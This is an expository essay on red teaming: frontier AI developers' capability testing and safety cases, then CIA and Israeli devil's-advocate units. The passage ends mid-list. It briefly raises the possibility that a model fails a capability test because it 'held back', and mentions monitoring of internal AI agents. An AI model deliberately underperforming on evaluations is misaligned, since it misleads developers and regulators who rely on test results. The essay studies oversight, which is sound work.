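# Red teams for frontier AI developers: staffing, sponsorship, escalation and influence

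## What a worst-case red team does and how a warning becomes a decision

A red team is a group that challenges an organisation's plans, beliefs or systems from the position of an adversary or a sceptic. The colour comes from war games. Prussian officers of the early nineteenth century used blue pieces for their own side and red for the enemy, and American planners gave red to the Soviet Union during the Cold War (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). Intelligence services and computer-security specialists later adopted the term, followed by AI developers. The term now covers two different jobs.

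### Challenge teams and testing teams

A challenge team argues against a judgement or a plan, often by making the case for the worst outcome. It examines assumptions, forecasts and documents, and produces an argument that someone in authority has to weigh. Examples are the CIA's Red Cell, created after the September 2001 attacks, and a devil's advocate, a person or unit assigned to argue the opposite of the prevailing view, whether or not they believe it.

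A testing team tries to make a system fail, or measures what dangerous things it can do, and reports the result. It might break into a computer network, or find out how much an AI model knows about biological weapons. Micah Zenko, a security analyst, makes the same distinction in *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners* between "decision-support" red teaming and the "vulnerability probe".

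Older documents use the words more loosely. The Defense Science Board, which independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, defined red teams broadly in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). It included devil's advocates, teams that play the enemy, and boards of experienced outsiders who offer their judgement, because all of them deliberately challenge the organisation that set them up. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) reserves "red cell" for a team that takes an adversary's viewpoint, which is not quite how the CIA uses the name.

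### What a finding can change at an AI developer

A frontier AI developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in existence. A red team's finding can affect four kinds of decision: whether to start or continue training a model, what the company's own staff and software agents may do with it before anyone outside has access, whether to release it and to whom, and which safeguards to put around it. Internal use is easy to overlook. *Safety Cases* (2024), a proposal for how developers should justify such decisions, treats it as a form of deployment and gives the automation of AI research as an example. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside assessors check whether the alarms that monitoring software raises about internal agents reach a reviewer.

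Red teams at AI developers are mostly testing teams, partly because of the safety frameworks that large developers publish. These policies list the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, the safeguards each one triggers and the people who decide. They create a constant demand for test results, but much less demand for someone to argue that the framework is wrong or that the company has misread its own results.

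Another is where the practice came from. Majumdar and his co-authors argue that AI developers borrowed a narrowed form of red teaming from computer security, so that an exercise in critical thinking about a whole project became a search for flaws in a finished model. They offer this as a critique and do not count how many teams work this way. Zenko found something similar in his experience with other organisations, where senior leaders were willing to have their operations probed but resisted having their vision or underlying assumptions questioned.

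For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to AI red teaming in China. Eleven said red teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it started just before release. A finding at that stage can delay the release or lead to a new safeguard, but it comes too late to affect how the developers designed or trained the system. The interviewees mostly tested for harmful content, and their employers included universities and e-commerce firms, so the study is weak evidence about teams that test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, although late testing causes the same problem whatever the kind of harm.

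### Why a test result needs an argument

Suppose a developer worries that its model could help terrorists build a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly. The testing team therefore sets a proxy task, for instance a set of questions on the subject, and the model scores below 50 per cent. Whether the model is safe to release depends on several further claims, which *Safety Cases* lists:

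- a model that fails the proxy task would also fail at the real thing;
- the testers drew out the model's full ability, including by training it further on the task;
- the model will not acquire the ability later, through new information or modification;
- the testers thought of the routes to harm that a determined attacker would think of.

The score establishes none of these. A team can prove that a model has a dangerous capability by showing it once, but a failed attempt may mean only that the team did not try hard enough or that the model held back.

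Engineers in other industries deal with this by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to cyberattacks and says its purpose is to make explicit an argument that developers already make implicitly when they rely on evaluations. Once the argument is on paper, someone can attack it. A checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) prompts the developer to ask whether it has looked for evidence against its own claim.

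A developer that reviews its own safety argument may still miss what it left out, and so may the official who reviews it. *Safety Cases* therefore recommends that a third-party red team write a "risk case" for the regulator to read beside the developer's safety case, with several rounds of reply, as in a trial. The idea draws on Charles Haddon-Cave, whose inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft led him to propose that safety cases become risk cases. The regulator would get a challenge team working on the output of a testing team. This remains a proposal, and it would be expensive if the case for danger received at least as much expert effort as the case for safety, as *Safety Cases* suggests.

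### Four design choices

Whether a red team of either kind matters depends largely on who staffs it, who sponsors it, what it may see, and where its findings go. The longest-running success described by the Defense Science Board, a US Navy programme, illustrates all four. The Navy started it in the early 1970s to look for weaknesses in its ballistic-missile submarines that the Soviet Union might exploit, and it was still running when the Board reported three decades later. The Board credited its survival to a few principles that had hardly changed, including highly competent people, stable funding, access to the details of the submarine programme, freedom to criticise, and accountability to a senior official who was outside that programme's management and could order corrections.

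**Staffing.** Temperament and rank matter as well as skill. The Board warned that many talented people lack the temperament for the work, and it described an engineer who must challenge the chief engineer after working for him before and expecting to do so again. In one of the Chinese projects that Ren and her colleagues studied, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another project's red team consisted of four part-time interns.

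**Sponsorship.** A sponsor is the senior person who commissions the team, protects its staff and budget, and makes others respond to its findings. The Board called this protection "top cover". The sponsor may be outside the team's reporting line, the chain of managers who decide its work, pay and promotions and receive its reports. A team can therefore have a sponsor and still depend for its pay rises on the people it criticises.

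Limiting a red team's access to information can be useful when the team plays an adversary. The US Missile Defense Agency, for example, wanted to know what an outsider could work out, so it restricted a red team of British citizens to foreign sources and unclassified American ones. Limited access is usually a handicap for a challenge team, however, because the team can't find the flaws in an argument without reading the evidence for it. As a partial remedy, Janssen (2026) suggests in *From Battlefield to Boardroom* that the team report a refusal of access as a finding in its own right.

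A red team can send its findings to the plan's owner, to that person's superior, or past management to the board. Internal audit, the third line in auditors' three lines model, takes the last route. It is independent of management, checks whether risk controls work and reports to the board. Janssen proposes that red teams do the same, with managers allowed to correct factual errors but not to soften or delete anything. This is one consultant's design, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it in practice. Where a finding goes first also determines how much it needs to be escalated, meaning passed to someone with more authority by a set route and within a set time.

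### Zenko, the British handbook and the Defense Science Board

Zenko distilled six practices in his book *Red Team* (2015), which Matthew Cancian's 2017 review, also titled *Red Team*, lists by name:

1. "The boss must buy in." A team is no use as cover for a decision that the leader has already taken.
2. "Outside and objective, while inside and aware." The team stays clear of the group's habits of thought but knows the organisation well enough to be heard.
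3. "Fearless skeptics with finesse." Members need nerve and tact together.
4. "Have a big bag of tricks." The tricks include the simple methods that a real adversary would choose.
5. "Be willing to hear bad news and act on it." The US Federal Aviation Administration failed here, when its own red team warned of critical security weaknesses before September 2001.
6. "Red team just enough, but no more." The exercise exists to improve decisions.

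Two of the six are about the leader and not the team, and Zenko soon grew more pessimistic about leaders. Six months after the book appeared, he wrote that senior people everywhere claim to value dissent in the abstract but remarkably few cultivate it. He reported that officials, commanders and executives saw no benefit in giving anyone an incentive to disagree, because they believed they already knew what was going on or that somebody would warn them in time. Junior staff told him after his talks that they were keen to red team their own institutions, but when he followed up, they reported no red teaming. These are impressions from a lecture tour, not survey findings. After writing this, Zenko became a partner in a consultancy that sells such exercises.

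The British handbook and the Defense Science Board agree with Zenko that a red team achieves little without a willing senior sponsor, but they differ on what the sponsor owes the team. The UK Ministry of Defence wants a sponsor who is prepared to accept the findings and act on them. The Board asked only for serious consideration, which it said "does not imply acceptance". The Board's standard is better for a worst-case team. Such a team will often be wrong, because it argues for outcomes that are mostly unlikely, and a sponsor bound to accept its findings would in effect give it a veto. However, a leader can claim to have seriously considered a finding without having done so. A written reply with reasons would at least give others something to check.

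They also differ on how long a team should last. The handbook recommends forming one for a particular project, with four to eight members, ideally six, who are a mix of experts and intelligent newcomers to the subject. The Navy's programme was a standing one. A temporary team can suit a single plan, which needs only one review, but a threat that keeps changing needs people who remember what it looked like last year. An AI developer that releases one model after another seems closer to the Navy's case.

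The handbook's third edition goes further and no longer centres on formal red teams. Because these take time to assemble and compete for scarce people, the handbook encourages everyone to acquire a "red team mindset" and apply quick challenge techniques to daily work. The Board had likewise considered culture more important than institutionalising red teaming or putting someone in charge of it. Zenko disagrees, arguing that a large organisation needs its routines and cannot consist entirely of mavericks. Promoting a mindset also gives nobody a budget, access rights or the duty to deliver bad news, and a manager who red teams her own plan still wants it to go ahead. The handbook itself warns that devil's advocacy done for show can raise confidence in a flawed plan, because people believe that it has passed a test. The ministry still had dedicated challengers. According to Modern Civil Service's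 *Skills* (2023), a government blog post, its Office of Net Assessment and Challenge advised the Defence Secretary directly.

The sources agree that red teaming should start early. *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming* (Zenko, 2025) recommends it as soon as there is a concept to examine, and only for the most consequential choices. The Board had seen too many organisations call for a red team after trouble had started or the money had been spent, though it cautioned that heavy-handed red teaming too early can kill a promising idea.

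### The path of a warning

Four things must happen for a warning to change a decision. The team finds the danger, the team delivers the finding to someone with the authority to decide, that person reads it closely enough to understand what it implies, and that person acts on it. Influence occurs at the last step, and means a change in a decision, its timing or its conditions that would not have happened without the finding. The US Air Force's red team judged itself by much the same standard, counting a success when its data altered a development plan or a purchase.

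Warnings fail at each of these steps, even when the red team is good at finding problems. From the early 1990s the US missile defence organisation assigned small groups of young officers and engineers to build devices that could defeat American defences, without using any classified information. They succeeded repeatedly, and several of their devices flew in actual tests. The Defense Science Board could not tell whether the missile defence programme had changed much as a result. One of Ren's interviewees had worked on a weather-prediction system where the red team showed that it could interrupt the sensors. The finding reached the leaders quickly enough, but they wanted the defenders to win and ordered the team to stop.

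A calculation with invented numbers shows how the steps combine. Suppose that a serious danger exists. The team has a 0.5 chance of finding it. If the team finds it, there is a 0.8 chance that the finding reaches a decision-maker; if it does, a 0.4 chance that the decision-maker properly reads it; and if so, a 0.25 chance that the decision changes. Because each probability is conditional on the step before, the chance of getting through all four is their product:

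0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.04

The organisation averts one such danger in twenty-five. It can now spend money on better detection or on better attention.

| | Found | Delivered | Read | Acted on | All four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Detection doubled | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Reading and acting both raised to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.256 |

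Even if the team caught every danger, the total would rise only to 0.08. If it missed half of them but leaders read and responded to its warnings, the total would be 0.256, more than three times as much. Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the product, so the later steps matter more here only because they start lower and have more room to rise. In an organisation with attentive leaders and poor tests, improving the tests would raise the total more.

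The figures are illustrative, and no study provides real ones. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. It assumes the danger is real, but a decision-maker has to respond without knowing whether it is. One who acts on four warnings out of five will sometimes delay a harmless model or pay for an unnecessary safeguard. False alarms also weaken later warnings, because a leader who has acted on several of them is likely to read the next report less carefully.

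## The CIA: a rejected devil's advocate, Team B and the Red Cell

American intelligence agencies have tried several ways of getting people to argue against the agencies' judgements. In 1974 they studied a permanent devil's advocate but never adopted it. In 1976 they let outside critics write rival assessments of Soviet forces and aims, one of which became a political weapon. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA set up the Red Cell, a small team to challenge its judgements. The team was still at work twenty years later. Each attempt depended on the Director of Central Intelligence, who then ran the CIA and coordinated the other agencies.

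### Colby asks for a challenge mechanism

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Two days earlier, the American intelligence agencies had judged in their joint watch report that a major Arab-Israeli war was unlikely in the immediate future. William Colby had been CIA director for about a month. He agreed with Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that the failure came less from a lack of facts than from how analysts had interpreted them. He told Kissinger that analysis needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus".

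James Marchio uses declassified memos to reconstruct what followed in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026). Marchio, who spent years evaluating the quality of analysis for the Director of National Intelligence, is sympathetic to Colby's idea. The Americans discussed a devil's advocate unit for sixteen months, whereas Israel set one up after the same war.

In December 1973 Colby's staff recommended a challenge mechanism to the US Intelligence Board, where the heads of the agencies met. It would sit outside the intelligence agencies and counter both consensus that reinforced itself and the tendency of analysts to become less alert after watching the same confrontation for years. The covering memo predicted that everyone would want such a mechanism but would disagree about the details.

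General Daniel Graham, who coordinated the agencies for Colby, tried the idea straight away by having one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974. He then suggested ways to make the role permanent for National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgements that the agencies write for the president and senior officials. The officer in charge of an estimate could appoint someone to look for loopholes in earlier papers on the subject, or an agency that disagreed with the others could act as the advocate. If the agencies had agreed unanimously on an estimate year after year, the advocate could write a dissent, labelled "artificial", for an annex.

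The Product Review Division, a unit of Colby's coordinating staff, finished the full proposal in November 1974. Its staff interviewed present and former heads of analytic offices and the national intelligence officers, who oversaw the estimates. The staff reasoned that no mechanism could work without these people's cooperation. That was a fair way to study feasibility, but most of the evidence therefore came from the managers whose work the advocate would attack.

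The gap they had identified was real. A Board of National Estimates used to question every major estimate before it went out, with one or more members in effect playing devil's advocate, but it no longer existed. Colby, who was now asking for a new source of challenge, had himself dissolved the board only recently, in 1973, partly because Kissinger complained that its estimates were vague, according to Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*. Most of the drafting had since passed to analysts whose main job was to report daily events.

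### The managers' objections and the replies

Most of the managers opposed a formal devil's advocate. The CIA's *Challenge Mechanism* (1974), a memo dated 27 November, answered several of their objections. Marchio attributes it to Richard Shryock, who headed the Product Review Division, although the released copy bears his deputy's title. The memo called the managers' comments persuasive "and a little frightening", because the managers seemed to think that the producers of intelligence were almost always right and should be left alone.

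One complaint was that the role is artificial, and that an advocate who knows he is acting, in front of colleagues who also know it, will take more and more extreme positions. Psychologists have since run experiments on this. The author proposed finding people who actually saw the subject differently. A rival group of experts with the same background and information would share the analysts' blind spots, so the author preferred "old China hands", former Kremlin-watchers and young case officers just back from abroad, who knew the subject but did not read all the daily reporting. This replaces assigned dissent with sincere dissent, but it relies on people who have other jobs and may be out of date.

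Managers also feared that a devil's advocate would confuse policymakers. One national intelligence officer asked what a reader should do with a contrary position that the agencies had no reason to think was correct. The author replied that the challenge should go to the analyst and not to the policymaker. When a paper seemed seriously weak, anyone in the intelligence agencies would be able to send a "challenge" memo to whoever had produced it, to alert them to something they might have overlooked or unconsciously suppressed.

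That would spare the policymaker any confusion, but it would also remove most of the pressure on the analyst. The author stated that analysts would not have to change their views, and expected a challenge to succeed or fail on its quality. But the analyst being criticised would judge that quality, and nobody senior would have to be told about the challenge. The memo did not even require a written reply.

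The most common objection was that analysts and their immediate managers could handle dissent better themselves, and should do so early in the drafting. George Carver, who headed the national intelligence officers, told Graham's successor that Colby had designed the officers' system to encourage debate. The chief of another coordinating staff thought that the head of each office should get his analysts to think like devil's advocates.

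The case for early challenge is sound, but the agencies' own reviews of past failures gave reason to doubt that analysts would provide it. According to the November memo, those reviews had found three occupational hazards. Analysts discounted information that contradicted their long-held convictions, individual doubts were lost in the collective view, and close attention to daily news obscured the larger picture. Analysts subject to these hazards would struggle to correct them without help. In January 1975, while the discussion was still going on, a review of the Cyprus crisis, in which a Greek-backed coup had led to a Turkish invasion, found that analysts had missed critical events despite mounting evidence. It partly blamed a familiar assumption that reason would prevail, and it recommended a system of devil's advocacy.

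Carver's sharper objection was that, although majorities are sometimes wrong, it is rash to assume that they always are. He also wrote that the proposal showed a disquieting lack of confidence in the analysts. But a devil's advocate makes sense even if the majority is usually right, provided that its errors would do great harm. Carver came close to granting this when he accepted that papers needed particular care if almost everyone agreed with them or if an error could be disastrous.

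The interviewees also raised practical objections. Some papers had very tight deadlines, and the interviewees disagreed about whether an advocate should step in before or after drafting. A former head of CIA analysis mentioned George Ball, the under secretary of state who had argued against President Johnson's Vietnam policy. He thought someone might play that role once, but that it would not work in general. Ball's example was discouraging, since Johnson's other advisers had repeatedly dismissed him.

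Even the sceptics made an exception for the worst case. A veteran of the old estimates office said that an estimate should commit itself as firmly as the evidence allowed, but that someone should also write a "worst case analysis" if the opposite outcome would be very serious for the United States. This was narrower than what Colby had asked for, but it is a clear statement of when a worst-case team is worthwhile.

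### The option that managers preferred

Despite the opposition, the Product Review Division set out a range of options. The smallest were a single ad hoc challenger or a few consultants, followed by a panel of three or four eminent figures. The largest was a new office with as many staff as the whole system of national intelligence officers. The division observed that managers generally found the options "least likely to have a real impact" on the agencies most acceptable.

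This was an impression from interviews, since nobody had tried most of the options, but it is still a useful warning for a sponsor. If the managers whose work is being challenged readily agree to a design, the most likely reason is that it will not trouble them much.

General Samuel Wilson, who had succeeded Graham, sent Colby a compromise in February 1975. Wilson favoured regular challenge as part of normal work but saw pitfalls in a separate institution. Under his plan the national intelligence officers would make sure that estimates gave minority views a proper hearing, and would report the main disputes to Colby or the Intelligence Board. Their chief would appoint a devil's advocate only for special cases, normally when a paper by several agencies met at least one of three conditions:

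- it was of unusual significance to US interests and policies;
- it contained clearly controversial judgements;
- it made estimates that, if wrong, would probably have very important and adverse effects on US attitudes and policies.

The advocate would be a senior, experienced officer who would argue the dissenting case throughout the assessment and seek out other dissenters. If a mistake might do very serious damage, the advocate and the responsible intelligence officer would report in writing to Colby or the board.

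This was a good design in several respects, because the advocate had rank, set conditions for appointment and a written route past the analysts to the top. But none of those conditions mentioned unanimity, although Graham had singled out unanimous estimates and an unchallenged consensus had been the problem in 1973. Carver, who had just advised Wilson against an elaborate, formal mechanism, would decide when to appoint an advocate. He could have let the role lapse by never finding a suitable case.

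The plan never got that far. Marchio found no record that Colby made a decision on it or that the board discussed it again. Colby may have let the national intelligence officers adopt parts of it informally. He was losing authority during 1975, as Congress investigated the CIA's past abuses and the White House resented how much he disclosed. No document connects his troubles with the fate of the proposal, but he was its only powerful advocate, and he left office within a year.

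### Team B and the problem of outside sponsors

If an organisation's own managers can suppress a challenge team, the obvious remedy is an outside sponsor. In 1976, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, wanted a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons because it believed the intelligence agencies' estimates were too optimistic.

The critics had some evidence. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, had compared 51 published American forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, made between 1962 and 1972, with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The low end of the forecast range never exceeded the actual number, and the high end did so in only nine cases. Three current and former intelligence officers later reviewed a decade of estimates and were less critical. They found that the agencies had a good record of detecting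 new weapons but a mixed record of predicting how many the Soviet Union would deploy, and had badly missed the growth of its long-range missile force. They also found that recent estimates set out their evidence more fully.

The advisory board made its formal request in August 1975. Colby had already arranged debates among the agencies on subjects such as missile accuracy, and he let members of the board brief his senior analysts. But he would not open the estimate itself to outsiders, because he feared that people promoting a policy would use it for their own purposes. He told President Ford that he found it hard to see how an ad hoc "independent" group could do a more thorough job than the agencies, and Ford shelved the idea.

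The proposal returned because of the 1976 presidential election. Early that year, Ronald Reagan challenged Ford for the Republican nomination and attacked détente, the policy of relaxing tension with Moscow. Ford won the New Hampshire primary by about one percentage point and stopped using the word "détente". By the middle of May he had 318 committed delegates to Reagan's 468. George H. W. Bush, a former Republican party chairman who had replaced Colby, approved the exercise on 26 May with the note "let her fly". Rovner argues that the White House authorised it as a gesture to conservatives, although Ford still hoped to revive arms control after the election.

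Carver, by now a deputy director, had warned Bush that hardliners on the advisory board thought intelligence officers should deliberately shape policy by stressing the worst things the Soviets could do. A worst-case team openly stresses the worst, but Carver worried that the same emphasis would enter the estimate itself, where readers would take it for the agencies' best judgement.

The exercise consisted of three separate contests, on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The A teams were government analysts already updating the annual estimate. Bush and a committee of the advisory board chose the outsiders for the B teams, who had access to the secret evidence. Marchio describes the teams on air defences and missile accuracy as collaborative and constructive, and they attracted no publicity. The team on objectives, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, produced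 what Marchio calls a lengthy polemic intent on discrediting the A team's analysts. Someone promptly leaked it, opponents of détente took it up, and Bush was angry.

Outside sponsorship gave the critics some independence, because the government analysts could neither block the exercise nor choose who would examine their work. But the advisory board had reached its own conclusion long before the teams met. In June 1975 it produced an "alternative" estimate warning that all three parts of the American nuclear deterrent might lose credibility by 1977. A year later it helped to pick the people who would test the official view. Rovner finds that neither Ford nor his senior officials then pressed the teams for a particular answer, but the selection had made such pressure largely unnecessary. A red team can be independent of the people it criticises and still have been created by a sponsor who wants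 a particular answer.

Sponsorship does not explain the whole result, however, because all three B teams had the same sponsors and selectors but different questions to answer. A new measurement or a better calculation can change a specialist's mind about missile accuracy. Soviet leaders' intentions were much harder to settle with evidence, and they were also an election issue in 1976. Three teams are too few to separate the effect of the question from that of the personalities. Even so, the comparison suggests that a sponsor should give a challenge team a question narrow enough for evidence to count against either side, and should let someone without a stake in the answer choose its members.

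The exercise is notorious, but its influence on policy is less clear. Rovner concludes that it moved intelligence towards the hardliners and away from the policy Ford privately preferred. Zenko, speaking at the launch of *Red Team*, said Bush did little with the B team's findings. The exercise certainly damaged the reputation of formal challenge. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who helped develop methods for questioning analysis, recalled it as "predictable failure and entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries", and regretted that the agencies had named a training technique after it.

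The agencies moved cautiously after that. In the late 1970s the director created a review panel of three outsiders with careers in government, the army and universities, and expected it to criticise major papers and propose alternative conclusions. In 1982, nine years after Colby's request, the head of the National Intelligence Council, which by then produced the estimates, asked the panel about using devil's advocates more systematically. The panel thought the technique valuable despite its mixed record, but recommended only a trial on one or at most two subjects.

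### Tenet's Red Cell

The attacks of September 2001 ended the resistance. On the evening of 12 September, CIA director George Tenet decided to form a group of contrarians, according to an extract from Zenko's book posted on the blog Isegoria. Jami Miscik, a senior manager of CIA analysis, and two senior analysts set it up the next morning. Tenet chose the name Red Cell because it sounded conspiratorial and alluring. Zenko reports that Tenet wanted the group's work to "piss off" senior officials and shock them by how much it differed from ordinary analysis.

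The founding staff of six or seven deliberately included no experts on terrorism. Zenko argues that specialists, who know their subject in the greatest detail, are the least likely to imagine a break with the past. The November 1974 memo had made a similar case for outsiders, but it called for people with deep knowledge of the region, while Tenet accepted people with none. The CyberWire's *The Red Cell* quotes a description of the staff as people willing to take their analysis "to a whole new zip code".

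Most Red Cell members came from the CIA's analytic directorate, and analysts from other agencies also served tours. One CIA analyst, Mark Henshaw, spent three years there. Rotation keeps members from falling into the same habits of dissent. It also sends them back to offices whose judgements they may have criticised, so a director's protection helps only if it continues after the tour.

The cell's terms of reference gave it unusual freedom to think unconventionally about the full range of subjects and to issue papers "intended to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment", in the words that Marchio quotes. Its papers carried a distinctive stamp, so no reader could mistake them for the CIA's considered view. This dealt with the old worry about confusing policymakers in much the way that Graham had proposed for his artificial dissents. Because the papers claimed only to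 provoke thought, they could also raise a false alarm without damaging the agency's credibility.

Calling a group a red team can also weaken its influence. Richard Haass, who had been a senior State Department official when the cell began, told Zenko that he doubted its influence. He suggested that once a team calls itself a red team, officials can dismiss its members as gadflies who are paid to disagree. A red team without the name, he thought, might be more dangerous to the bureaucracy. Zenko thought that the cell had "tremendous appeal and traction" but accepted that readers had grown used to it being different.

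A declassified Red Cell report of 13 March 2003, on how to exploit the idea of exile for Saddam Hussein, is numbered 107. If the cell numbered its reports in sequence from the beginning, it was producing about six a month. The invasion of Iraq began a week after that report, and a second paper on Saddam's exile followed on 18 March. A paper of March 2010, which the teaching notes to Zenko's book recommend as a model, warned against counting on public apathy to sustain West European support for the war in Afghanistan.

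The CIA tried to time these papers to the calendars of the president and his diplomats because, Zenko explains, officials will not read a controversial memo about a problem that is not on their minds. This should improve the odds that a decision-maker reads a warning. It works less well for dangers that are not yet on anyone's agenda, which are the kind Tenet had created the cell to find.

Tenet's backing was the Red Cell's main advantage over Colby's devil's advocate. He personally ordered its creation, and it began work within days, before managers could spend a year on the details. Marchio writes that in both 1973 and 2001 it took an intelligence failure and strong support from the director to make the agencies consider such a body. He adds that the Red Cell closely resembled the options most widely accepted in 1974, because it was small, sat outside the main producing organisation and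 worked only on selected issues. He counts this in the early study's favour, but that study had also warned that the most acceptable options were the least likely to have a real effect. Nobody was required to respond to the Red Cell's papers or to delay an estimate for them.

There is little public evidence that the Red Cell influenced decisions. Marchio calls it a success but doesn't name a decision it changed. The Council on Foreign Relations, in a discussion question for students, lists the cell's alternative analyses before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as an example of successful red teaming. This is evidence that the cell took part, but not that its analyses changed the decision. The raid's success doesn't show that either, because President Obama might have ordered the same raid without them. The analyses may still have been useful by giving him a better sense of the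 odds or more confidence in going ahead. Much of the cell's work is secret, so its actual record could be better than the public one.

The cell outlasted its founder and was still operating in 2021, by which time its work had expanded from terrorism to most regions and subjects. Marchio's 2026 account does not mention a closure, but the cell's present status is uncertain.

### From a special unit to a legal duty

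The Red Cell did not change how ordinary analysis was done. The failure to prevent the attacks of 2001 and the agencies' false judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction persuaded Congress to go further. The commission that investigated the attacks wanted a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a Director of National Intelligence to lead all the agencies, and made that official responsible for "alternative analysis (commonly referred to as 'red team analysis')" of the information and conclusions in intelligence products. Colby's successors therefore had a legal duty to ensure that someone challenged the agencies' work, whereas he had been unable to get a decision on a devil's advocate.

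In 2005 a presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure went further and asked for a formal system of contrarian groups that were "licensed to be troublesome". It had also learned from Team B, and insisted that these groups take truly contrary positions, not just harder-line ones. Worst-case teams often make the mistake of always arguing for a greater threat. That makes them predictable, and they will never catch an organisation that has already exaggerated the threat, as the agencies had with Iraq.

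Working analysts were given a milder rule. A 2007 intelligence directive set standards for all analysis, and the fourth required alternative analysis "where appropriate". Analysts were to use structured analytic techniques as far as possible. These are set procedures for questioning a judgement, such as listing several explanations and checking the evidence against each. Analysts can apply many of them to their own drafts, so the standard came close to what the managers of 1974 had wanted, which was for the people who produced the analysis to challenge it themselves. Marchio regards the techniques as a less confrontational and more "bureaucratically palatable" way of doing what Colby's mechanism was meant to do.

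The duty did not ensure that analysts used structured techniques. Heuer said in 2009 that the techniques were still the exception at the National Intelligence Council. Stephen Coulthart, who studied their use in the State Department's intelligence bureau, found no solid evidence on how often or why analysts used them, although the government had trained thousands of people. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reported that the agencies had greatly increased their use of the techniques, but that most did not systematically track how often they used them or the effect on the quality of analysis.

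## Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit and the warnings of September 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled the Gaza Strip, sent more than a thousand fighters into southern Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israeli military intelligence failed to warn of the attack, although it had had a devil's advocate unit for almost fifty years. The unit's head later wrote that he had warned four times in the weeks before the attack that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. By his account, the warning reached people who could have acted on it but had no visible effect.

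### A standing unit inside military intelligence

After the October 1973 war, Israel set up the kind of unit that Colby never got. The news magazine Al Majalla dates it to 1974. The unit is formally called the Department of Control and nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite turned out to be true.

Al Majalla traces the unit to the commission that investigated the failure of 1973 under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) lists four of the commission's larger proposals, which would have taken power away from military intelligence: an intelligence adviser for the prime minister, a stronger research unit in the foreign ministry, an analysis unit in the Mossad (the foreign intelligence service), and a military intelligence branch confined to military questions. Other agencies did acquire analysts.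 But military intelligence resisted losing its leading role and politicians did not insist, while the devil's advocate unit, which left that role intact, survived.

The Military Intelligence Directorate, known as Aman, is part of the headquarters of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). It prepares the national intelligence assessment for the whole government, an arrangement that Roll considers unusual among liberal democracies. Aman's Research Division writes the assessments, and the Devil's Advocate Unit argues against them.

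Kuperwasser, who headed the Research Division for five years until June 2006, describes the unit's procedure in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). The unit's officers criticised the analysts' papers and wrote opposing ones. They also explored worst cases by writing about sudden deteriorations that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Their memos went directly to the office of Aman's director and to all major decision-makers, so the researchers they criticised could not block the memos. Al Majalla adds that the unit could see the same intelligence as the researchers.

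Kuperwasser, the former head of the division under criticism, was responding to critics who wanted to take the national assessment away from the army. He cited the unit as evidence that officers heard opposing views, and said that analysts respected its staff and gave their conclusions strong consideration.

The director of Aman is a major general, and a brigadier general headed the Research Division in 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* calls the unit's head an officer but does not give his name or rank. His standing with the director may matter more than his rank. David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza used Aman's internal documents for a 2023 history of the unit. They found that it was more effective when the director trusted its head, according to Kobi Michael's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review for the Israeli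 research institute INSS.

The historians also describe how the unit's job, which was to shock and unsettle, strained its relations with the researchers. If researchers come to see the unit as a nuisance, it can lose its place in the routine discussions where they form their views, and then it reacts too late. The historians recommend more dialogue, so that researchers take the criticism less personally. That should help, but a unit that depends on the researchers' goodwill may also soften its objections.

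### A smaller unit with fewer listeners

The unit once attracted ambitious people. Al Majalla names Yaakov Amidror and Amos Gilad, two prominent figures in Israeli security, among its former members. In 2007 Kuperwasser still described its staff as very experienced officers known for original thinking. Tamir Hayman, Aman's director in 2019, decided to make the unit a civilian body, though The Times of Israel still called its head an officer in 2023.

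By October 2024 the unit had shrunk to "only a handful of staff", according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, an opinion article. It gives no earlier headcount, so the size of the decline is unclear. Avner Barnea, a former senior official of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, makes a stronger claim in *"Hamas Is Deterred" as Wishful Thinking*, published in the army's journal. He regrets that the professional body recommended by the Agranat Commission for challenging fixed ideas had melted away in recent years. A small staff can read only a little, and the unit's historians worried that the growing volume of data was widening the gap between what Aman collected and what the unit could examine.

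Kuperwasser had become far more critical by 2025. In *The "Perfect Storm" That Led to the Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, a chapter in a Hebrew book published by the army, he argues that four safeguards adopted after 1973 had all worn away:

- The Devil's Advocate Unit had lost weight, and people paid less attention to its messages.
- At least five bodies shared responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza, but they worked from similar information with similar methods.
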